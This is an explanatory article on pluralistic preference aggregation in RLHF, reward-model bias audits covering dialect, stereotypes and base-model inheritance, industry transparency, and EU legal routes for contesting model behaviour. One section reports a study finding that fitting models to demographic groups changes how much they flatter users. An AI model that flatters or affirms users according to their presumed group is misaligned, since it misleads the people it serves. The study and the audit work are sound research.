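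The calculation depends on having the right features, and the paper used 15 for chatbot answers without claiming that 15 are enough. The company must also know roughly which choices the model will face and keep each person's votes separate. The paper does not say who should set the floors, but it points out that ordinary RLHF already distributes harm across people, so a company that refuses to set floors is still choosing how to distribute it.

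### Separate scores for separate people

Pooling may be unnecessary when one person's answer does not affect anyone else. A company can instead fit several reward models, each to a cluster of people who vote alike. Halpern and colleagues write that the company can then show the user several answers, draft a statement that the clusters could share, match the user to a cluster, or vary the answers at random. To personalize further, a company can estimate a few numbers for each user that adjust a shared reward model to that person's taste.

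Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for this last step. Suppose 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications. A pooled model learns to be direct, so the 40% never get the answers they prefer. Someone in the minority on length, formality and technical depth gets answers that don't suit them on all three. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks, and argues that users who seem content with pooled models have never had a personalised one to compare.

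The obvious objections to personalisation are cost, loss of shared standards and manipulation. Gârbacea replies that small add-ons to a common model keep the cost down, and that personalisation should have limits. Tone, length and format may vary freely, but facts, safety information and anything that could harm third parties should be the same for everyone. Political and other value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards. Manipulation is harder to answer, because a model that can predict which arguments persuade someone could use them to manipulate that person. Gârbacea considers this danger manageable and notes that a pooled model also imposes its norms on people.

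This is convincing for the necklace question, where a short answer for one user does not disadvantage another. Somebody would still have to make a pooled decision about where tone ends and substance begins. But users could contest the profile the system has learned about them, which Gârbacea wants them to be able to see, correct, override and delete. People who are affected by a model without using it would have no profile to correct.

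Personal reward models also need data that show how people differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. If every candidate answer reflects the same outlook, the votes cannot show who would have preferred a different one. Prompting a model to write deliberately different candidates helped considerably.

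### Fitting a model to a group can change how much it flatters

A model that learns what a group likes to hear might also learn to flatter. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes. They trained each model to give a group's most common answers to survey questions. In the most effective version, a model's match with its own group rose from 29% to 41% on questions where groups differed.

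They then gave the models 200 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other Reddit users. The posts gave little or no hint of the writer's group. On average, models fitted to Democrats affirmed the writers more than before, and models fitted to Republicans affirmed them less. The decrease appeared in all four models and the increase in three. The Democrat-fitted models were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it. So fitting a model to a group can increase one kind of flattery while reducing another, and an audit that averages the measures may miss both changes. Zhao and colleagues found that such averaging hid between half and seven-tenths of the change within a model.

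Some of this may reflect a group's views rather than flattery. A model that has learned a group's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, even if it flatters users no more than before. The study fitted models to groups, not individual users, so it is only indirect evidence about Gârbacea's proposal.

### Asking people more than one question

If the problem is that one vote cannot show how much a person cares, the direct remedy is to collect more information from each person, for example by asking the same question twice. Suppose two populations both split 50–50 between A and B. In the first, nobody cares which they get, while in the second, half strongly want A and half strongly want B. When asked twice, people in the first population repeat their choice half the time, and those in the second do so nearly 99% of the time (at η = 5).

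Two votes per person on the same pair are not always enough. In the example of 20 people who badly want A and 80 who slightly prefer B, about 31% would choose A twice and 31% would choose B twice. A third vote breaks the tie, with 24% choosing A all three times and 19% choosing B. This assumes that people choose afresh each time. In practice they would remember the question, so a company would have to use similar pairs instead.

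Halpern and colleagues report stronger results under extra assumptions. If the benefit a person gets from an answer is a weighted sum of known features, their choice on one pair of answers gives information about their choices on others, and two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what kinds of people make up the population. Having people pick the best of three answers can also work. The time someone takes to choose may indicate how strong their preference is. Companies that already record how strongly annotators prefer an answer could keep that information at little cost, but people who know their strength of feeling counts have a reason to exaggerate it.

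Even with several votes per person, the lower limit of about η/2 still applies unless the rule sometimes favours an answer that loses every head-to-head contest. Richer questions can improve on that limit only if the company lets a minority that cares a great deal override a majority that cares a little.

### What happened when a study kept the disagreement

The proposals so far rest mostly on theory, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of handling disagreement on real models. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers were all on gender-related subjects and came from a model without safety filtering. About three people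 rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed about 85% of the time.

Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The number of ratings shown below for each version is estimated from the study's totals.

| Handling of disagreement | Ratings left, roughly | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
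| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 at most | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did, but it probably also gave the models about three times as much data. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but the article doesn't mention doing so when comparing the rules. The extra data is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because averaging leaves only one rating per answer and still did 45% better than majority voting. However, majority voting had less data than averaging if the study dropped answers that had no majority because three people chose three different points on the scale. The result for unanimous answers may be poor largely because there were so few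 of them.

The success of averaging suggests that the benefit may come more from knowing how toxic people found an answer than from preserving each person's view, because an average discards individual dissent but keeps some of its strength. Another test in the study supports this interpretation, since five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than ratings simplified to yes or no.

The result may not carry over to reward models, for two reasons. First, Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. When they trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, this method reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement learning method reduced it by only 0.020. Second, the toxicity scores came from an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

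A model can become less toxic without treating people more fairly. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by 0.035 than those trained on men's. A company could reduce toxicity further by using only the strictest raters' ratings. For someone who wants less toxic answers, the study is good evidence against majority voting, but it did not measure whether outvoted people were happier with the result.

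### Why a challenge needs a value as well as a theorem

The Pell Grant example shows that no rule can meet every reasonable demand. A rule that always follows the majority must leave the grant out, while a rule that always maximises average benefit must mention it. More data cannot resolve this conflict, because it exists even when everyone's benefits are known exactly.

A challenger who cites only the distortion of RLHF is therefore easy to answer. The company can cite another theorem, that Nash learning would let 51 people impose an answer that 49 rank last. The challenger has to say which loss matters more and why. One might argue that people with a great deal at stake should not lose to people who hardly care. On that view, the remedy is to ask further questions, because single votes cannot show who has more at stake. Someone who thinks each person's vote should count equally, however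 strongly they feel, would reject that remedy and could ask for a maximal lottery instead.

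## Testing what the scores reward

A challenger can accept the company's annotators and voting rule and still object to the scores, because a reward model can score texts wrongly even when everyone agrees on what it should measure. The challenger can test for this without knowing how the model works, by changing something about a text that should not matter and checking whether the score changes.

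### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models, which anyone can download and run, for bias against African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and used software to make an AAL version of each prompt and answer. The software applied ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher.

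All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but gave the higher score to an answer containing the number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also tended to score mainstream English answers above AAL answers, even when the prompt was in AAL. This may not be a fault, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

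The main weakness of the test is the automatic rewriting. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so a reward model might mark a text down because it looks odd. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs that people had written. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no clear difference. But this test also differed from how reward models are normally used, because most of the texts were tweets, which the models scored without a prompt.

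*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, August 2026) tested ten open reward models on reasoning problems written in both AAL and standard American English. Only the wording of the problem changed, while the answer stayed the same. Eight of the ten models showed a significant average difference in score, but the effects were small, and in every model the direction changed between topics. Across all the models, scores were 0.43 points higher for standard English on algorithm problems, but 0.14 points higher for AAL on planning problems and 0.08 points higher for AAL on logic problems. There was no clear difference in mathematics.

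Elle also had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever". Fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than fragments found only in standard English, such as "Calculate". This is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, because the fragments also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to the question. But the result suggests that a penalty on whole texts need not come from low scores for particular words.

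The second study makes it hard to claim that there is a general penalty on AAL. But it does not refute the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found, because it measured something different. Elle changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed, and a shift that affects every answer to a question equally makes no difference to training. The accuracy test checks which of two answers scores higher, which does affect training. Someone who thinks a chatbot serves AAL speakers badly should therefore test pairs of answers on the topic in dispute, using language that AAL speakers wrote themselves.

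### Averages that hide opposite biases

A single bias score can make a model look unbiased when opposite biases cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models, partly with StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations. The leading models tended to score the anti-stereotypical sentence higher on pairs about race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher on pairs about gender and profession.

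For example, a reward model might prefer the stereotype in 45% of pairs about race and religion and in 55% of pairs about gender and profession. The test has 1,054 pairs about race and religion and 1,069 about gender and profession, so the overall figure would be 50%, which looks neutral.

A company could not answer such a finding by pointing to a high benchmark rank. Among the 24 models with published RewardBench results, higher-ranked models tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, so higher-ranked models were, if anything, more likely to prefer the stereotype.

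Challengers also need to check how much their results depend on the wording of the test prompt. On a set of everyday moral judgements, one leading model picked the acceptable action 39% of the time when the prompt was a fixed, general question, and 99.6% of the time when the prompt included an instruction about what to look for. A company could fairly dismiss a complaint that relied only on the first figure.

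### Changes that should not matter

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) standardizes this kind of testing with ten set changes. Five alter the prompt by adding emphasis such as quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, or typing errors. The other five alter the answers through synonyms, greater length, structured formatting, translation, or translation combined with formatting.

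For each pair of answers, the researchers calculate the reward model's confidence in the better answer before and after the change. This confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r(better) − r(worse)). A fall in confidence can reveal a weakness even if the better answer still scores higher. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so an average fall of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.4.

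Chance might also produce such a fall. If a stray web link made no difference, each rise or fall in confidence would have been equally likely to go the other way. The researchers therefore reverse the signs of the individual changes at random, many times, and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in 4 of 999 trials, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. They also correct for the number of tests, since some would otherwise look significant by chance.

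Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on chat prompts and report that 21 failed both when the prompt changed and when the answers changed. Their detailed results show only 15 models losing significant confidence under at least one change of each kind. Another seven did so only when the answers changed, and four had no significant loss. Translation affected 22 models and synonyms affected 20. However, the paper describes these two changes as altering the core meaning of the answers, in which case some loss of confidence may be right. A stray link in the prompt is a cleaner test because it clearly should not affect which answer is better.

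They then tested whether these weaknesses affect language models trained with the reward models. They chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one language model on clean text and another on altered text. GPT-5 judged which of the two gave better answers. The riskier the reward model, the worse the language model trained on altered text performed in this comparison, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation would probably be weaker across all 26 reward models, because the researchers picked these ten from opposite ends of the risk range.

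### Whose opinions the scores match

Many disputed questions have no better answer to test against, but a tester can still ask whose views the scores resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys and had them score every possible response. The method converts these scores into shares that add up to 100%, with each response's share proportional to e raised to the power of its score. It then measures how far those shares are from a social group's actual answers:

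alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of shares) / (largest possible distance)

On a question with three ordered responses, a reward model's shares might be 50%, 30% and 20%, while a group's answers split 20%, 30% and 50%. Turning one into the other requires moving 30% of the total two steps along the scale, a distance of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

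How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot conversations. On the survey questions, though, the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and hardly similar at all for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

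Some of this agreement could come from the method. Scores have no natural unit, and a reward model whose scores lie close together will give every response a similar share. It will then best match the most evenly divided group, whatever that group prefers. If all three responses in the example had equal shares, a group split 40–30–30 would get an alignment of 0.95 and one split 80–10–10 only 0.65. A tester can check this by repeating the comparison with a dummy model that gives every response the same score.

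Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for. This barely changed the results, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. Most of the data date from 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model, by training it further on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the base model's leanings survive this training. They tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, by having each one score every word or fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

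Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did. The Gemma group ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. On average, five of the Gemma group's ten highest-scoring answers were relationship words and none were achievement words. The Llama group's top ten averaged 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words.

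These ten models were not all trained on the same comparisons, so their training data might have explained the difference. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences, in which the Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

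With another dataset, increasing the data to about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it did not close the gap between either of them and reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba.

A likely explanation is that the comparisons contained little information about whether love is greater than freedom, so the reward model kept what the base model had learned from its original training text. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the Gemma and Llama language models before any reward training.

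Two companies could therefore buy the same votes from the same representative annotators, count them by the same rule, and end up with reward models that favour different values. A recount would not reveal the problem, because a fair vote can still produce an unfair score. The language model that each company trains also starts from a base model, so such a leaning can enter through both that base model and the scores. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers and two dimensions of value, and it does not show how much a finished chatbot's advice would change.

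### Comparing the scores with the votes

Someone who has the original comparisons can check how often the scores contradict them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a small open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Of all 160,800 pairs in the dataset, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected in 26%. An earlier version of the reward model, which had not yet learned from this dataset, allowed them to split the figure. In 18% of all pairs, both versions contradicted the annotator. In the other 8%, the earlier version had agreed with the annotator and the later one did not. (The abstract words the 26% as if it applied only to pairs on which an AI labeller disagreed with the annotators, but the calculation in the paper uses the whole dataset.)

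The 26% is not an error rate. If three-quarters of people prefer long answers and the company collects one vote per pair, a reward model that has learned the majority view perfectly will contradict a quarter of the votes. Some votes may also not reflect a real preference. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as a second judge, and it found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. It agreed with the annotator on only 34% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got "wrong", compared with 86% of those that both got right.

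When the reward model's scores contradict an annotator's vote, the annotator or the model may be wrong, or the vote may reflect a minority opinion. The company would need several votes per pair to tell these cases apart. A challenger could still compare scores with votes to find patterns, such as scores that contradict one group of annotators much more often than another.

Revel and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of an answer adds to its score when the other features stay the same. In the model trained on the dataset, harmlessness added 2.09 points, whereas in the earlier version it had subtracted 0.85. Eloquence still added 0.81, although nobody had asked for it. When the researchers had another model reword a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone, agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%.

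### Tracing a score to its labels

A challenger who has found a bias may want to know which votes caused it. The direct method is to remove a vote, retrain the reward model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every vote. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, adapted them to reward models. The tester first needs a small set of comparisons that they trust. The influence of a training vote d is then

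I(d) = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) describes how the loss on that one vote changes as the reward model's weights change, and ∇L(trusted) describes the same for the loss on the trusted set. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain those weights. A positive result means that counting the vote more heavily in training would raise the reward model's loss on the trusted set.

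To look for a bias towards length, Min and colleagues built a trusted set in which the better answer was always concise. They then planted errors in 15,000 real comparisons by reversing 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. When a random planted error was compared with a random untouched label, the method ranked the error as more harmful about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For planted errors that favoured flattery, the figure was 71%.

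They also applied the method to HH-RLHF data without planted errors. People who reviewed the 100 labels it ranked as most harmful judged 47 to be wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged only 13 wrong. The method is therefore a good way to choose labels for review, but a company that deleted every label it flagged would also discard many correct ones.

The results depend heavily on the trusted set. Fifty examples were enough, but the 80% fell to 62% when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset. The trusted set also defines what counts as an error. If it contains only concise answers, a vote for the long necklace answer may look harmful even though the annotator meant it. The method could then remove a minority's votes, or even a majority's, in the name of quality control. A challenger should ask who chose the trusted examples before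 accepting the results.

### What a tester needs and what companies disclose

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Paired texts and systematic changes | Scores for texts that the tester chooses |
| Comparison with surveys | Scores, and survey answers broken down by group |
| Effect of the base model | Scores from reward models with known base models; for a controlled test, the comparisons and the means to retrain |
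| Agreement with annotators | Scores and the original comparisons; an earlier version of the reward model shows what training changed |
| Influence functions | The original comparisons, access to the reward model's internal weights, and a trusted set |

The first two tests require only that a company let outsiders submit texts and see scores. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 blog post, called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to give researchers this access. It suggested that companies might worry about helping competitors copy their models, but argued that reward models seem to carry less of this risk than base models. All the audits described here still relied on openly released reward models or ones the researchers had trained themselves.

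Public documents supply little of the missing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including what data people created for training and what instructions those workers received. The average was about 40 out of 100, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can score high. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. The overall average was 58 in 2024, but the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the new edition made several indicators stricter, which may account for part of the fall.

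Anthropic's system card and OpenAI's training summary, both from 2026, are no more helpful on this point. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reviewed 13 developers in 2026. According to AIhub's *report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review looked at whether developers share usage information, support research on social impact, report incidents and share user feedback. A company could do well on all four without revealing who its annotators were or what its reward model favours.

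### From open models to closed ones

The findings on open reward models may not hold for the ones behind commercial chatbots. The open models had at most about 70 billion parameters, and many date from 2024 or earlier. A large company may have far more comparisons, which could remove some of what a reward model inherits, and it may combine the reward model with rubrics and automatic checks that offset its biases or add to them. Elle's dialect study warns that closed systems could amplify or reduce the disparities it found. Since open models differ in the direction of their biases, their average is a poor guide to any particular closed model. Outsiders can still use the open results to put specific questions to a company, which could answer many of them by running the same tests.

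An outsider can also test the chatbot directly, by asking the same question in two dialects, for example. A difference would be a good reason to complain, but it could come from the base model, the reward model or some other part of training. In principle, the outsider can get closer to the scores by running the formula for the trained model backwards:

β · (r(y) − r(y′)) = log(π(y)/π_base(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_base(y′))

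For the necklace answers at β = 1, this converts the trained model's 75% back into a lead of 1.10 points. Christian and colleagues used a version of this calculation to compare Llama with Gemma, and "Freedom" came out ahead of "Love" in all 21 pairings of models they tried. For a commercial chatbot, the outsider would need probabilities from both the finished model and the model it was trained from. The result would reflect all the training in between, so it could reveal a bias but not whether human votes caused it.

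## Routes by which affected people can object

Suppose Ruth, who lives in Dublin and speaks African American Language (AAL), gets worse answers from a chatbot when she writes in AAL than when she asks the same questions in mainstream English. She asks 50 questions in both varieties and keeps the results. She knows that open reward models are less accurate on AAL, and suspects that the reward model used to train this chatbot has the same fault.

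Ruth can't prove it from outside, but the company could find out by running her 50 pairs through its reward model. She needs a way to make the company do this and, if she is right, correct the scores.

### Decisions about one person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

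Article 22 does not cover Ruth's current complaint, because a poor answer from a chatbot is not a decision of this kind. But suppose an employer uses the same model to rank job applications, and the model marks hers down for a phrase in AAL. If the employer rejects her without anyone looking at the application, she can contest the rejection.

Whether Ruth could also contest the reward model's scores depends on what counts as a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that the EU's Court of Justice has read the word broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the court held that a credit agency's score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The comparison with a reward model is weak, because the credit score described the loan applicant, while the reward model scored sample answers long before Ruth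 applied for the job. Article 22 could get her application reconsidered, but the next AAL speaker would face the same model.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand one if three conditions hold:

- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, made the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 86 leaves out those for critical infrastructure.
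- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 therefore also applies when a recruiter reads the model's ranking before rejecting Ruth, whereas Article 22 may not. But the explanation need only cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The employer might truthfully tell her that the model rated her letter as unclear. Because the employer did not train the model, it has no records of who the annotators were or the method for combining their votes.

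BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations given under Article 86 of the EU AI Act must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 gives no right to a review. According to an AlgoSoc opinion piece, its practical effect is likely to be limited because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

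### Whether Article 86 applies yet

*Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment did not change Article 86 or its start date, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027.

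On one reading, Ruth can already demand an explanation under Article 86, because anyone can check whether a system is on the list. On the other, she cannot do so yet, because no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Another amended provision supports the second reading. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. So although Article 86 is in force, Ruth cannot be sure of being able to use it before December 2027. She may not be able to use it even then if the employer's system was on the market before that date and its design has not changed significantly since.

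### Regulators and group actions

Both articles require a significant effect on one person, which suits a lost job but not a small bias that affects many users. If the bias made one extra answer in 25 worse for AAL speakers, someone who asked ten questions a week would get about 20 worse answers a year and might not be able to tell which ones. A million such users would get about 20 million worse answers a year, but no single answer would justify a legal case.

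Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale, even if they have not been harmed themselves. If one company develops both a chatbot and the model inside it, the amended Act generally makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for enforcement.

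The AI Office can act on a complaint. Under rules set by the European Parliament and Council, it can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, make the company keep relevant data, inspect its premises and bring in independent experts. A company that refuses can face penalties for each day of delay. The AI Office could use these powers to have Ruth's 50 pairs run through the reward model.

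Her complaint is still likely to fail, because she has to point to a rule that the company broke. The Act's duty to look for and correct bias applies only to high-risk systems, which don't include a chatbot that answers everyday questions. The amendment allows developers of other systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A company therefore can't simply say that privacy law stops it from testing for dialect bias, but this permission doesn't require it to test.

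Ruth also has few rights in the procedure. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a case, the Office must reply within four months, but the amendment sets no such deadline for replying to an individual. It also gives the company, but not the complainant, a right to see the case file.

EU law gives groups standing, the right to bring a case. The AI Act is covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, which allows approved organisations, such as consumer associations, to sue on behalf of many consumers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the relevant articles have applied since 27 July 2026. An organisation seeking a court order to stop a practice need not prove that each consumer suffered a loss. This deals with the problem of diffuse harm, but the organisation must still show that the company broke a law the directive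 covers.

Equality law may offer a better basis for objecting. The EU forbids indirect racial discrimination in services offered to the public, and worse service for AAL speakers could qualify. A national equality body could then use the amended AI Act to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for them if necessary. This power covers documents that exist because of the Act, so it may not extend to the annotators' individual votes, which a company might keep only for its own purposes.

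### How OpenAI turned disagreement into proposals

Ruth could instead go to the developer. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, and has asked the public about it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking.

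The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher found that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the manual method becomes impractical as the number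 of participants grows.

OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to do with each proposal:

- They adopted a clarification on political content. According to a page from the vendor OwnYourAI, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any political topic. Both versions forbid content that exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them.
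- They did not adopt a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI declined it because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale. OwnYourAI lists it as deferred.
- They deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until they had done more research and product work.

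OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the participants. People who judge one answer at a time may not consider what happens when a chatbot produces millions of tailored political messages. But the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions without checking the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI acknowledges that a process this automated may not be legitimate enough.

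This process would probably have missed Ruth's complaint. The study concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, and the automated method rewarded changes that raised overall agreement. If 2% of participants spoke AAL, a change that removed all their disagreements would raise average agreement from 80% to only 80.4%. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model was itself trained on human preference data. If that training had led it to misjudge AAL, the tool for finding objections would have had the same fault Ruth was objecting to.

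### Criteria instead of votes

In January 2026, OpenAI released more of what the participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, some prepared in advance and others written by participants. People rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria were to include Islamic context, while another was to leave out moral or religious commentary.

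These criteria give a critic more to work with than a vote. A vote shows that someone preferred one answer, while a criterion gives a reason that others can dispute. But combining criteria also requires a rule. The full version of CoVal keeps all the usable criteria and scores an answer by adding up, for each criterion that the answer meets,

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

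and dividing by the highest possible total for that prompt. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. One that a single participant wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10, because other participants did not see it.

A core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict. In the Senegal example, it left out both the request for Islamic context and the request to avoid religious commentary. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

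They tested both versions on new answers to 140 prompts, with 982 people. Individual people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core version. This suggests that the core version loses little. But the crowd's ranking averaged each answer's position, much as the Borda rule does, so the test could miss a loss that mattered only to a small group.

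For Ruth, an earlier step could matter more, in which language models removed criteria that seemed unclear, irrelevant or too subjective. Some ungrammatical criteria survived, but she could reasonably ask whether the models removed criteria written in AAL more often than others. She could also propose a criterion, such as "give the same quality of answer in any dialect". OpenAI would not have to use it, since the criteria represent the participants' views and not the company's.

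### Consultation and the right to a review

In a consultation, the company asks for views and decides what to do with them. Under a right to review, an affected person can start the process, and someone must examine the complaint and answer it.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves them. Members of the public can send feedback or publish criticism, and OpenAI credits them with many past changes. In the article, OpenAI does not promise them an answer or describe a way to appeal.

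The Model Spec still helps Ruth in one way. OpenAI argues that a public document lets people tell whether some behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The Model Spec already requires models to be fair, so worse answers in AAL look like a bug, and Ruth only needs to show that the model breaks an existing rule. But OpenAI says it may resolve a mismatch by changing either the model's behaviour or the Model Spec, and the company decides which.

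Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, in which members of the public helped draft principles for a model, was also a consultation. Critics can quote a published constitution, such as Anthropic's for Claude, but publishing one doesn't by itself oblige anyone to answer them.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on the company's social networks, is probably the closest thing to a court that a large technology company has set up. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, credits such bodies with making decisions less arbitrary, but also cites criticism that the board's dependence on Meta limits its independence, its access to data and its influence on what the company does next. Because the board's role is to review content moderation, people cannot use it to complain about how a language model learned to score answers.

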